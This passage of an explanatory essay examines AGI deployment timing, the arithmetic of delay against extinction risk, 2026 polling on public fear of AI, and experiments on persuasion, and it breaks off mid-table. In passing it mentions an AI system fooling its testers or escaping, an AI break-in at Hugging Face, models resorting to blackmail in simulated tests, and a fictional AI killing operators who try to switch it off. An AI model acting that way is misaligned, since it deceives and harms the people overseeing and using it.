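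Bostrom favours moving quickly to AGI and then pausing for some months, or a few years, before using it fully, because he thinks researchers will learn fastest once they have a finished system to study. This is nearly the opposite of the Terrans' advice to act early. Which advice is better depends on whether people could safely study such a system and still switch it off. If it could fool its testers or escape, as Carlsmith feared, it would be most dangerous to leave running just when researchers could learn the most from it.

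He also lists ways a pause could backfire. People might pause too early, see no benefit and refuse to pause again when it mattered. The work might move to secret or military programmes. A temporary halt could become permanent, or governments could build an oppressive system to enforce it. Campaigning might also push some people into violence. He says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

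Häggström finds this disclaimer inadequate. He complains that the paper leaves out future generations and "says not a word about consent", which he thinks suggests a "shockingly elitist mindset". The surgery comparison makes the omission of consent easy to see, because surgeons need permission even for an operation that is clearly in the patient's interest. A launch would affect billions of people with different interests. Bostrom says the best launch date is generally earlier for old, sick and poor people than for young and comfortable ones.

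According to *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, but selfish people who value their own survival should be willing to take bigger gambles. If so, that is a good reason not to let a handful of executives decide whether to deploy AGI.

### What a year's delay would have to achieve

A rougher sum makes the trade-off easier to see. There are about 8.2 billion people, and about 60 million die each year. Suppose that a safe superintelligence would end all deaths from the day it was switched on, so that a year's delay costs 60 million lives. If the same delay lowers the chance of extinction by 0.75 percentage points, it saves an expected

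0.0075 × 8.2 billion = 61.5 million lives,

or about as many as die while people wait. The table shows the break-even point for other delays, assuming that 60 million people go on dying each year.

| Delay | Deaths while waiting | Reduction in extinction risk needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 5 million | 0.06 percentage points |
| One year | 60 million | 0.73 percentage points |
| Five years | 300 million | 3.7 percentage points |
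| Twenty years | 1.2 billion | 14.6 percentage points |

By this calculation, even if a delay removed all the risk of extinction, someone who puts that risk at 5 per cent could justify waiting about seven years at most, and someone who puts it at 50 per cent could justify up to 68 years.

The assumption that superintelligence would end all deaths strongly favors the case for speed. Some people would still die in accidents, and some diseases might resist treatment. If superintelligence only ever prevented a tenth of deaths, a year's delay would lead to about 6 million more deaths, and cutting the risk of extinction by about 0.07 percentage points would offset them. A slow rollout would change the estimate much less. New treatments need trials, factories and clinics, but a year's delay would push back every later stage too, so it would still lead to about 60 million more deaths if deaths eventually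 stopped.

The sum also counts every death equally, although most people who die in an ordinary year are old and extinction would kill children as well. This matters a lot if AI cures diseases without reversing ageing, because the old would then gain far fewer years than the young would lose. The sum leaves out possible benefits of superintelligence, such as relieving pain and poverty or preventing other disasters. It also leaves out the risk that people survive but lose control for good.

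Counting future generations would change the result most. Häggström cites an older estimate of Bostrom's that 10¹⁶ people could still live on Earth. If each of their lives counted as much as one today, a year's delay that lowered the risk of extinction by only about one in 170 million would be worth 60 million deaths. Häggström avoids this argument because he thinks the danger to people now alive is reason enough to act. In *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Bostrom deliberately counted only existing people, but he said in the comments on LessWrong's copy of the paper that he wouldn't argue this was the correct way to look at the question.

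The 0.75 points is also an assumption, and nobody knows how to measure the real figure. A one-year pause might achieve much more than that if the leading laboratories stopped and worked on safety together. If only the careful ones stopped, it might achieve nothing or make extinction more likely, in which case the expected deaths from extinction would add to the deaths caused by the delay itself.

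## How many people are afraid, and of what

In American polls from September and October 2026, the share of people who thought AI threatens human survival, or worried that it does, ranged from 33 to 73 per cent. Much of that variation comes from differences in the questions.

### Concern, belief and probability

A survey can measure how much the thought of extinction bothers people, whether they think the danger is real, or how likely they think it is. These don't always go together. A nervous flyer may worry a lot about a crash while knowing that one is unlikely. Someone else may think AI will probably kill everyone eventually but rarely worry about it.

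Since 2023, the polling company YouGov has asked people in the United States how concerned they are about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". People can read this question in two ways, and their answers don't show which reading they used. Someone who thinks AI could never do such a thing might answer "not at all concerned" because he doesn't worry about it, or "very concerned" because the end of the human race would concern anybody.

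Questions about belief avoid this problem, but the answers can fail to show how likely people think the outcome is. In September 2026, YouGov's *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human* (2026) asked the British public whether AI ending all human life was a "realistic or unrealistic prospect". Someone who puts the chance at 2 per cent and someone who puts it at 90 per cent could both call it realistic.

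To find out how likely people think extinction is, a pollster has to ask for a number and set a date. Carlsmith's own estimate, for example, was 5 per cent by 2070. The best-known polls of autumn 2026 instead offered words such as "moderate" and "high". Those answers give only a rough idea of how likely people think extinction is, because different people attach different numbers to the same word.

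### The American polls of autumn 2026

Public First, a London research firm, surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico between 13 and 15 September. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17 per cent said advanced AI was almost certain to destroy humanity, 20 per cent called the risk significant and 26 per cent called it moderate. The headlines about a fearful majority combine all three groups, which total 63 per cent. The first two total 37 per cent.

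"Moderate risk" is so vague that it is hard to say which total is better. Someone who shared Carlsmith's original estimate could call the risk moderate because one chance in twenty is fairly small, or significant because everyone would die. The question also seems to have had no deadline, since The Express Tribune says it asked about AI "eventually" destroying humanity. A person who expects this to happen in 500 years could answer "almost certain". Around the same time, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, made a much more specific claim, putting the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within the next decade at more than 10 per cent.

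*The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes the Politico poll, but the poll's figures are about risk, not terror. Someone can call a risk moderate without being terrified. When YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 Americans that spring to choose words for their feelings about advances in AI, 54 per cent chose "cautious" and 47 per cent chose "concerned".

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 38 per cent of American adults were very concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival, and 35 per cent were somewhat concerned. Another 14 per cent were not so concerned, and 11 per cent were not concerned at all. The phrase "could potentially threaten" sets a low bar because it covers even dangers that are unlikely to end humanity.

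YouGov also interviewed 2,051 American adults for CBS between 16 and 18 September. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most of them worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. The question also covers harms much smaller than extinction, so it is a poor guide to how many people fear extinction.

A few weeks later, ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reported a poll of 2,545 adults that ABC and the Washington Post had commissioned from Ipsos. Of those polled, 33 per cent saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI. Ipsos uses a panel based on random selection, so its samples are more dependable than those of surveys that rely on volunteers.

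The magazine The Argument polled registered voters around the start of June and found that 27 per cent thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

The table separates the people who gave a strong answer from everyone who expressed at least moderate worry or saw at least a moderate risk.

| Poll in 2026 | Dates and sample | Strong answers | Strong and milder answers together |
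|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument | 29 May to 3 June, 3,008 registered voters | 27% (extinction is likely) | – |
| Politico | 13 to 15 September, 2,064 adults | 37% (almost certain or significant risk) | 63% (adding moderate risk) |
| Quinnipiac | Released 30 September, adults | 38% (very concerned) | 73% (adding somewhat concerned) |
| ABC and Washington Post | 9 to 13 October, 2,545 adults | 33% (high risk) | – |

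These polls used different wordings, but in each one between 27 and 38 per cent of respondents gave strong answers. About a third of Americans therefore seem to hold the fear fairly firmly, and another quarter to a third more mildly. A politician can cite real figures to say that most Americans think AI threatens humanity, but that majority includes people whose worry may be slight.

Strong fear is more common among Democrats. ABC found that 40 per cent of them saw a high risk of extinction, compared with 34 per cent of independents and 24 per cent of Republicans. The gap was smaller in the Politico poll. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports that 17 per cent of both Donald Trump's and Kamala Harris's voters in the 2024 election thought destruction almost certain. The two groups differed mainly in the next category, "significant", which 17 per cent of Trump's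 voters and 26 per cent of Harris's chose.

### Whether fear rose after the summer's incidents

Pollsters have rarely asked Americans the same question about AI over many years, according to Our World in Data. One exception is YouGov's question about how concerned people are that AI could cause the end of the human race. In April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, 19 per cent of 20,810 adults were very concerned and 27 per cent somewhat concerned, or 46 per cent in all. Although the technology was improving quickly, the total fell to 43 per cent that November, according to YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), and to 36 per cent at the end of 2024, according to MarketingProfs.

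Concern then rose. Well before the events of summer 2026, YouGov (2025) found more people concerned about AI ending the human race than in March 2025. By September 2026, 61 per cent of liberals were concerned, up from 42 per cent in 2023, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. The figure for conservatives had barely changed, from 45 to 44 per cent.

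Frightening news doesn't fully explain the change, because it should have made conservatives more worried too, though perhaps by less. Party politics may account for some of the difference. Trump has called warnings about AI a hoax, which gives people who trust him a reason to discount them. Democrats were also not especially suspicious of AI until recently. In late 2024, 56 per cent of them had confidence in AI to act in the public interest, compared with 45 per cent of Republicans, according to Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026). But YouGov's comparison covers three years, so it can't show how much of the change among liberals came in the last few months.

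The timing makes it plausible that the summer's events had some effect. OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face in late July. In early September a researcher at Anthropic publicly resigned, fearing that AI could be on a path to wiping out humanity, and on 12 September Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down. Politico's pollsters began their interviews the next day. According to The Straits Times, 69 per cent of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September said they had followed the news of AI companies asking for a slowdown. About half the people in the Politico poll thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe their own warnings, while 26 per cent thought the warnings were marketing.

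The events of the summer don't appear to have caused a jump in public concern about AI. Quinnipiac asked in March and September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. In March, 55 per cent expected more harm, 11 points higher than a year earlier, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In September, the figure was 53 per cent, so the large increase came before the summer. Distrust of the people building AI had also grown by then. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that the share of Americans who thought the people leading AI development didn't represent their interests rose from 37 per cent in April 2025 to 47 per cent in March 2026.

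Reuters and Ipsos found that the share of people who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36 per cent in August to 39 per cent in September, the highest since they began asking in March. But the September poll had only 1,277 respondents. If the August poll was about the same size, chance alone could easily produce a difference of up to almost 4 points.

These questions are about AI in general, and people could become more afraid of extinction without changing their minds about how AI affects their daily lives. The survival question would be a better test, but Quinnipiac compared its September results with March's only for the question about daily life. Politico's poll also has no published results from before the summer for comparison.

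In March 2026, YouGov found that 41 per cent of Americans were concerned that "a technology" would cause the end of the human race. In September, Quinnipiac found that 73 per cent were concerned about AI potentially threatening the human race's survival. The difference is not reliable evidence that concern rose, because Quinnipiac's wording is much easier to agree with.

The best available comparison is probably between the 27 per cent of voters who thought extinction likely in June and the 33 per cent of adults who saw a high risk of it in October. Because the wording and samples differed, these figures are consistent with a modest increase or none. A survey of the same people before and after OpenAI's disclosure would provide better evidence. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) finished interviewing 1,320 Americans about AI on 19 July, just before the disclosure, so it is well placed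 to repeat its questions.

The warnings may also have increased fear only temporarily. Concern in YouGov's series fell by 10 points between April 2023 and the end of 2024, as AI became more familiar to most people. Pollsters surveyed people in mid-September 2026 during one of the most alarming weeks of AI news so far.

### Britain, Canada and other countries

Politico's pollsters asked the same questions on the same dates in Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain, surveying more than 2,000 people in each country. The results appear in a Ukrainian report, Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026). In each country, 55 to 65 per cent of people saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and 22 to 33 per cent thought the risk was very low or didn't exist.

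People outside the United States therefore share the fear, even though they live farther from the leading laboratories and hear less about them. The clearest difference is in the share who thought destruction almost certain, which was 17 per cent in the United States but averaged 12 per cent across all six countries and about 11 per cent across the other five. The six-country average for those who called the risk moderate, 25.8 per cent, was almost identical to the American figure.

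All six countries are rich democracies, so these results are weak evidence of opinion in China, India or most of the rest of the world. Translation could also account for some of the differences, because the German or Spanish words for "significant" and "moderate" may suggest slightly different amounts of risk from the English ones.

Britons seem to have reacted to the same news. In September, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing worry after a week of warnings. Here too, the worry might have started growing before the warnings, and worry about AI's impact covers far more than extinction.

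### People using AI, and AI acting alone

Quinnipiac also asked Americans whether they worried more about people using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so. Fifty-two per cent worried more about people and 33 per cent about agents. Two per cent volunteered that neither would harm humanity, and 12 per cent gave no opinion.

Together with the survival question, this sets a limit on how many people can have a rogue AI foremost in their minds. Since 73 per cent of adults were concerned about survival and only 33 per cent worried more about agents, at least

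73 − 33 = 40 per cent

of adults were concerned about survival without agents being their greater worry. That is more than half of everyone who was concerned. Some of these people may be thinking of terrorists, or of governments that let AI run their weapons.

CBS asked a different question and found the same order. A majority worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, and a larger majority worried that people would use it to harm others. CBS didn't make anyone choose between the two, and its result shows that many people fear both. So the 52 per cent in Quinnipiac's poll may also worry about AI acting on its own, but think that criminals are more likely to do harm, or will do it sooner.

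In Britain, YouGov used an AI interviewer that let people explain their views in their own words. Of those interviewed, 32 per cent raised misuse and online harms such as fraud, deepfakes and abusive content, more than raised ethics and fairness. They did so without being given a list that included misuse, but much of what they described was ordinary crime rather than human extinction.

Some survey questions do not separate misuse from an AI acting alone. In September 2025, Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) asked 2,000 adults whether AI could soon "be used in ways that are dangerous", and gave making weapons and blackmailing users as examples. 63 per cent said yes. Making a chemical weapon with AI would be misuse by a person, but an AI might blackmail its user without being told to. Demand Progress is an advocacy group, and the question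 named two alarming possibilities before people answered, which probably raised the share who said yes.

Still, a third of Americans are more worried about autonomous agents than about other humans, which is a large share. Before 2026, little in the news suggested that an agent could do serious harm by itself, and Quinnipiac's poll came two months after the public learned about the break-in at Hugging Face. Quinnipiac's report gives no earlier figure for this question, so this level of worry could be recent or long-standing.

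### Jobs, hacking and elections

When pollsters put extinction on a list with other dangers, more people choose the others. The ABC poll asked how high the risk of several possible consequences was:

| Possible consequence of the growth of AI | Americans who see a high risk |
|---|---|
| AI hacks secure computer systems | 73% |
| Many jobs disappear | 65% |
| People lose the ability to make decisions without AI | 62% |
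| Economic inequality increases | 54% |
| Humanity goes extinct | 33% |

It makes sense that extinction ranks lower. AI systems have already hacked into a company, and many people know someone who worries about their job, but nobody has seen AI cause an extinction. Calling a risk "high" is mostly a judgement about how likely it is. A person might think job losses far more likely than extinction and still consider extinction the more important danger, because it would be so much worse.

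The worry about jobs is older than the summer's incidents and is shared across party lines. In March, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 70 per cent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. In April, *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reported that 56 per cent of voters thought AI hurt job creation and 21 per cent thought it helped, while 63 per cent thought it hurt privacy. In the ABC poll, majorities of every party, age group and income group saw a high risk that many jobs would disappear.

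People are often less worried about their own jobs than about everybody else's. At the end of 2024, 72 per cent of Americans were not concerned about losing their job or having their hours cut because of AI, while 36 per cent were concerned about it ending the human race. They also expected AI to do more damage to society and the economy than to their own lives. This may have changed since then, but people who fear mass unemployment don't necessarily expect to lose their own jobs.

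In a CBS poll, people who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about other things it might do. Losing a job to a machine could make larger disasters easier to believe in, but it is just as possible that gloomy people expect the worst about everything. A single poll isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

Fears about AI entered the top ten of Chapman University's yearly survey of Americans' fears for the first time in 2026, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026). AI harming the political process ranked third, behind corrupt officials and another world war, and AI harming the economy ranked seventh. AI replacing people at work and AI damaging personal relationships were also in the top 25. Chapman collected the data in the spring, before the break-in at Hugging Face.

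Americans were already worried about AI's effect on politics in May 2024, when Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen asked 1,330 adults about eight possible results of AI (*Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, 2025). Faked recordings that could influence an election worried people most, with almost 40 per cent extremely concerned and another 18 per cent very concerned. Scams that trick people out of personal information came second. Robots caring for the elderly worried far fewer people.

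In April 2023, at least four other possible causes of human extinction worried more Americans than AI did. When YouGov (2025) asked people in August 2025 to pick up to three causes most likely to end humanity, 55 per cent picked nuclear war, 34 per cent climate change and 26 per cent a pandemic. A person can be afraid of AI and still think nuclear war is more likely to end humanity.

### Users, experts and the young

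People who use AI more tend to worry about it less. Palm and her colleagues found that people who had used tools such as ChatGPT were about a quarter of a point less concerned on a seven-point scale, after adjusting for education, income, religion and other factors. Chapman's survey showed the same pattern. Using AI may reassure people, or worried people may avoid it.

The fear of extinction may not follow this rule. Palm and her colleagues did not ask about it. At the end of 2024, YouGov found that 49 per cent of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about the end of the human race, compared with 36 per cent of all adults. In its March 2026 survey, 43 per cent of people who had worked in the technology industry were concerned about a technology ending humanity, about the same as the 41 per cent of everyone else. By August 2026, the Rutgers survey found that 48 per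 cent of daily users were worried about AI, compared with half of all Americans.

People who say they know a great deal about AI may not, so the 49 per cent may describe confident people more than informed ones. Even so, the figures are evidence against the idea that people fear extinction only because they have never used a chatbot. Someone can find AI helpful with emails and also conclude that a much more powerful version would be dangerous.

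Young people use AI a lot but are among the most pessimistic about it. In the ABC poll, 65 per cent of people under 30 thought AI was bad for society, compared with 53 per cent of people aged 40 and over. ABC didn't report an age difference in views on extinction, so young people may worry more about finding work or losing the habit of making their own decisions than about extinction.

### The disasters people have in mind

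Interviews occasionally give a better idea than percentages of what people imagine when they hear that AI might end humanity. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from rural Minnesota, took part in a poll for the Associated Press in autumn 2026. He says in the Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) that his main worry is losing jobs, including his own, and he describes a line of self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate all day and night. He then brings up *The Terminator*, in which, as he remembers it, "the robots came back and killed everybody", and says that people "relate to that".

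Theusch moved easily from a disaster that could cost him his wages to one that kills everybody. He is only one man, but his answer suggests why it is risky to sort people into those who fear for their jobs and those who fear extinction. In the same poll, about 8 in 10 people said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers, so a large number must have said both.

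Other people imagine a disaster much less like a film. One man over 55 told YouGov's AI interviewer in Britain that the manipulation of news and social media was becoming very sophisticated and would "all end in chaos". In this scenario, people can no longer tell what is true and society falls apart, even if no AI has goals of its own.

Even a person who mentions *The Terminator* may not be thinking of a machine that hates people. In the second film, the military computer Skynet starts a nuclear war after its operators panic and try to switch it off. The operators are obstacles to Skynet, as the crew is to HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Viewers may remember the metal skeletons and red eyes better than this motive.

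### Whether people fear indifference or malevolence

None of these surveys separates an indifferent AI from a malevolent one, so they can't show how many people share the fear that Bostrom and Yudkowsky described. Quinnipiac's "autonomous AI agents doing harm to humanity" would include both an AI that harmed people as a side effect of pursuing another goal and one that wanted to harm them. CBS's question about AI acting on its own "to harm people" might fit a malevolent AI slightly better, because it could imply that harm is the AI's aim.

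Two surveys came a little closer to measuring fear of an indifferent superintelligence, but neither isolated it. Palm and her colleagues asked how worried people were that robots could become sentient or conscious, but an AI doesn't need to be conscious to be dangerous, and a conscious one might be kind. In a California Insider reader survey, 76 per cent of respondents expected advanced AI to develop objectives that humans hadn't specified, and 79 per cent expected AI to act in ways that conflict with human interests at some point. These are beliefs about misalignment, and they fit a hateful AI as well as an indifferent one. The respondents also chose to take part, so they may differ a great deal from the public.

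A suitable survey would begin by asking people whether they think AI could destroy humanity and, if so, how they imagine it would happen. They should answer in their own words before seeing any list, because the list would put ideas in their heads. An interviewer could then ask which of these came closest to what they had in mind:

- People would use AI to kill other people.
- An AI would want people to suffer or die.
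- An AI would attack people because they might switch it off or get in its way.
- An AI would destroy things people need while pursuing some other goal, without caring what happened to them.
- An AI that was trying to help would make a terrible mistake.
- Something else, or nothing in particular.

The order of the first five options should vary from person to person, and people should be able to pick more than one before choosing the one they think is most likely. The last option may be popular, because many people probably have a general feeling that a very powerful machine would be bad but have never thought about its motives. Without that option, they would have to invent an opinion. The word "indifferent" is best left out, since some people use it to mean harmless.

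Even then, people might choose the fourth answer without having considered it before. Comparing their choices with what they first wrote would show how often that happened. If 5 per cent described an uncaring AI unprompted and 40 per cent chose one from the list, the public would be open to the idea but wouldn't yet hold it.

A second question could test the main step in the argument: "Could an AI that had nothing against people still wipe them out?" Someone who answers no probably thinks a machine has to hate us to be dangerous, whatever they feel about AI in general. People who answer yes accept that indifference is enough but may still think this outcome very unlikely, so a pollster would also need to ask for its probability by a particular year.

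An ordinary survey of 2,000 people would be large enough for this. If a third of them worried most about AI acting alone, as in Quinnipiac's poll, the survey could ask about 660 people what sort of AI they had in mind, with a margin of error of about 4 percentage points.

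## What happens when people hear the argument

Polls can't show whether the argument makes people afraid, so researchers have presented it to people and checked whether their answers changed. They used short texts, news headlines, packets of articles and a public talk. People's fear usually rose, though mostly by a small amount.

Some researchers questioned the same people before and after they read the message. This is cheap, but people may answer differently the second time because they have guessed what the researcher hopes to see or forgotten their first answers. Other researchers randomly divided people into groups and gave only some groups the message. The groups then differ only by chance and by what they read, so a large enough difference in their answers is probably due to the message.

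### Short written arguments

*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports on four polls in which AI Impacts tested its list of arguments on about 570 Americans in 2024, 500 of them in the largest poll. People first estimated how likely it was that very advanced AI, if developed, would cause humanity to go extinct or be substantially disempowered. They then read one of eleven short texts, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave their estimate again.

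In the largest poll, 20 per cent of people raised their estimate, 15 per cent lowered it and 65 per cent kept it the same. The average rise was 1.3 percentage points, which is small compared with the average starting estimate of 24 per cent and the median of 11 per cent.

The effect may not even be real. The percentages mean that roughly 100 people went up and 75 went down. If the texts did nothing and people who changed their answers were equally likely to go either way, a gap at least that big would still occur about 7 per cent of the time.

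One of the eleven texts was a control that was only about AI making a large contribution to music production. AI Impacts introduced it, like the others, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, and people rated it the third most compelling. It did better than only two of the real arguments at raising estimates. All the texts scored between 2 and 3 out of 5 on average.

Ratings of how compelling an argument is therefore can't be a good measure of how much it persuades people. One person rated a text 4 out of 5, then cut their estimate of the danger from 26 per cent to zero. Campaigners who ask a focus group which message is most convincing could easily pick one that changes nobody's mind.

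People's answers also depended on how they entered them. Some typed a number, some moved a slider and some pressed a button for a range, such as 5 to 25 per cent. People with sliders changed their answers more often in both directions, and AI Impacts suspects that many of them couldn't set the slider to the same spot twice. People with buttons gave substantially lower estimates from the start. Two of the buttons were for "less than 1 per cent" and "1 to 5 per cent", which may have made a low answer look normal. The format may well have affected estimates more than the arguments did, so comparisons between surveys need to account for it.

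### An evening at Harvard

People hear much more of the argument at a live event than they get from a paragraph. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, and the audience questioned him for another 13. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event and published the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

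Participants estimated the probability that future AI would cause extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", assuming that AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people whose two sets of answers could be matched, the average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Twenty-nine raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 did not change it. The change was largest among those who knew least about the subject.

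| What attendees already knew | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

These results have several problems. Soares gave the talk and co-wrote both the book it promoted and the study of its effect. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about that book and started out about twice as pessimistic as the people AI Impacts polled. Only half of the roughly 180 attendees completed both surveys. There was no comparison group, and people may feel some pressure to agree with a speaker they have just applauded, even in an anonymous survey. Respondents answered in ranges, so moving one step in the middle of the scale counted as a 20-point change.

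Nine of the fifteen newcomers moved up and none moved down, so the result for this group is still hard to dismiss. A single paragraph produced much less movement.

It is less clear how people's estimates changed over a longer period. If hearing the argument permanently raised them, attendees who had already read a lot about it should have arrived more worried than the newcomers. Kestin and Soares found no significant difference between the groups at the start, and by the end of the evening, those who knew least tended to give the higher estimates. Perhaps the effect of a first hearing wears off, or people who read further find good objections. The newcomers who attended may also have been more worried than most people new to the argument. Surveying the same people a few months later would help distinguish these explanations.

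Newcomers' confidence in their estimates also rose most, by 0.8 on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole group. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs. But an hour with a fluent speaker could raise people's confidence whether or not the speaker was right.

### When people hear the other side

In its first, much smaller poll, AI Impacts had printed counterarguments under each argument. Of the 40 participants, 21 lowered their estimate and only seven raised it, often after saying they found the argument fairly compelling. The group dropped the counterarguments from later polls, and estimates went up overall.

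Chance alone would produce a split as lopsided as 21 to seven only about 1 per cent of the time. But AI Impacts didn't randomly assign who saw the counterarguments, so something else about that first poll could explain the difference.

The counterarguments on the group's list are not decisive. One reply to the argument about competent agents is that power takes many forms, and greater competence might not outweigh all the others. That is a reason for doubt, but it still leaves a lot of room for danger. If a reply like that can turn a small rise in people's estimates into a fall, they probably had little basis for those estimates.

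Kestin also raised counterarguments at Harvard, such as whether language models might be easier to align than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from what people write. Most people who changed their minds still became more afraid. Soares was there to answer the counterarguments, which may explain why the result differed from that of the AI Impacts study. A commenter on that study had suggested following each counterargument with a reply for this reason. However, the two audiences were too different to be sure.

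Outside experiments, people usually hear the argument from one person and the rebuttal from another, often weeks apart. Tests that present only one side probably overestimate how much the argument changes public opinion.

### The arguments closest to indifference

Two of the AI Impacts texts describe something close to the fear of an indifferent superintelligence. The "second species" argument is essentially Russell's gorilla problem, and the "competent non-aligned agents" argument is a short version of the case that capable AI systems with the wrong goals would take control.

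Both arguments ranked roughly in the middle at raising estimates. Three others did better. One is that AI gives some people enough power to impose a future that everyone else would hate, another is that it speeds up the invention of other dangerous technologies, and the third is that events move too fast for people to steer. AI Impacts describes these as normal human processes getting out of hand. This fits the Quinnipiac poll, in which more Americans worried about people using AI to do harm than about AI agents acting alone.

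The ranking isn't reliable, though. With 500 people and eleven texts, only about 45 people read each text, and about 16 of them would have changed their answer. Having a few different readers could have moved an argument several places in the ranking.

An appeal to expert opinion did worst. According to the AI Impacts list, typical members of the relevant expert groups frequently put the chance of extinction or something similar at between 0.4 and 5 per cent. Half of the people polled had initially put it at 11 per cent or higher, so the experts' lower estimates could have reassured them. In the first round of tests in Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives.

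Neither of the two middling texts tests indifference specifically. The second species argument is about the AI's ability and doesn't mention its motives. The other argument mentions goals that conflict with human welfare, which a machine could have whether it hated people or was indifferent to them. A proper test would give people two versions of the same story that differed only in the AI's motive. If people's estimates typically differ by about 25 points, and each person gives one answer, the test would need nearly 6,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 1.3 points.

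Some related experiments suggest that making AI seem more like a person has little immediate effect. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 718 Americans neutral articles about language models or recommendation systems. Some read a version in which the systems "think" and make decisions, while others read one with the human terms edited out. On twelve of the thirteen outcomes, the evidence favoured no meaningful difference between the two versions, and on the other it was inconclusive. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, an earlier experiment on a nationally representative sample, reports that images of menacing film AIs didn't change people's opinions about developing, funding or banning AI. Describing AI as a "Pandora's box" did produce less support than describing it as social progress.

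These results are mild evidence against the suspicion that people fear AI only because writers and film-makers personify it. They don't rule out a slow effect from decades of *Terminator* films, because everyone in the control group of such an experiment has grown up with those films too.

### Headlines and longer reading

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest randomised test, three experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly in the United States and the rest in Britain. One group read five news headlines and opening passages about AI as a threat to human existence. A second group read about present harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten all the headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ only in content, not in tone.

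The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point in both experiments that used a five-point scale. This is better evidence that warnings change people's beliefs than either AI Impacts or the Harvard event provides. The change is modest, though, and on a ten-point scale the effect was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

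The "capability" question was also muddled, because it asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each problem. Someone can believe that AI is capable of causing a catastrophe and still think it never will. Hoes and Gilardi recognised this after their first experiment and added separate questions about likelihood and impact.

Hou and colleagues tested a more intensive intervention between January and May 2026. They gave 97 people a "Doomsday" packet with extracts from three published pieces: an overview of catastrophic AI risks, a newspaper article about the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and a report from Anthropic about AI models that resorted to blackmail in simulated tests. Afterwards, participants were more pessimistic about AI's effect on society and had less faith in safety testing. Bayes factors showed that the data fit a change about 147,000 times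 better than no change for views of AI's effect on society, and 37 times better for faith in safety testing.

Those numbers measure how sure we can be that views changed, not how much they changed. The results were inconclusive for the question closest to the fear of superintelligence, which was whether people would lose control of AI. People's expectations about AI replacing workers hardly changed.

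The test also had an avoidable weakness. To avoid repetition, Hou and colleagues asked different questions about control and safety testing before and after the reading. If the second set tended to draw less confident answers, people's confidence would seem to fall whatever they had read. The researchers could have dealt with this by comparing the Doomsday group with the readers of the neutral articles, who answered the same two sets, but they compared the group only with its own earlier answers.

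People who had read the Doomsday packet also described a chatbot in more human terms than before. If the effect is real, people can read that a machine would be dangerous without having any human feelings and still come away picturing a person. But the Bayes factor was only 2.7, which Hou and colleagues call strong evidence, although elsewhere they describe a slightly larger figure as weak.

### Whether extinction stories distract from present harms

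In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes and replies to the editorial. Critics who agree with the editors think attention is limited, so each story about superintelligence replaces one about biased software or deepfake pornography. Some add that the focus on superintelligence benefits technology companies, because lawmakers busy with a speculative future are less likely to regulate the products on sale now.

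Hoes and Gilardi designed their experiments to test this objection. If it is right about ordinary readers, people who have just seen extinction headlines should rate present harms lower than people who have seen none. The table shows the difference in ratings.

| Rating of AI's present harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
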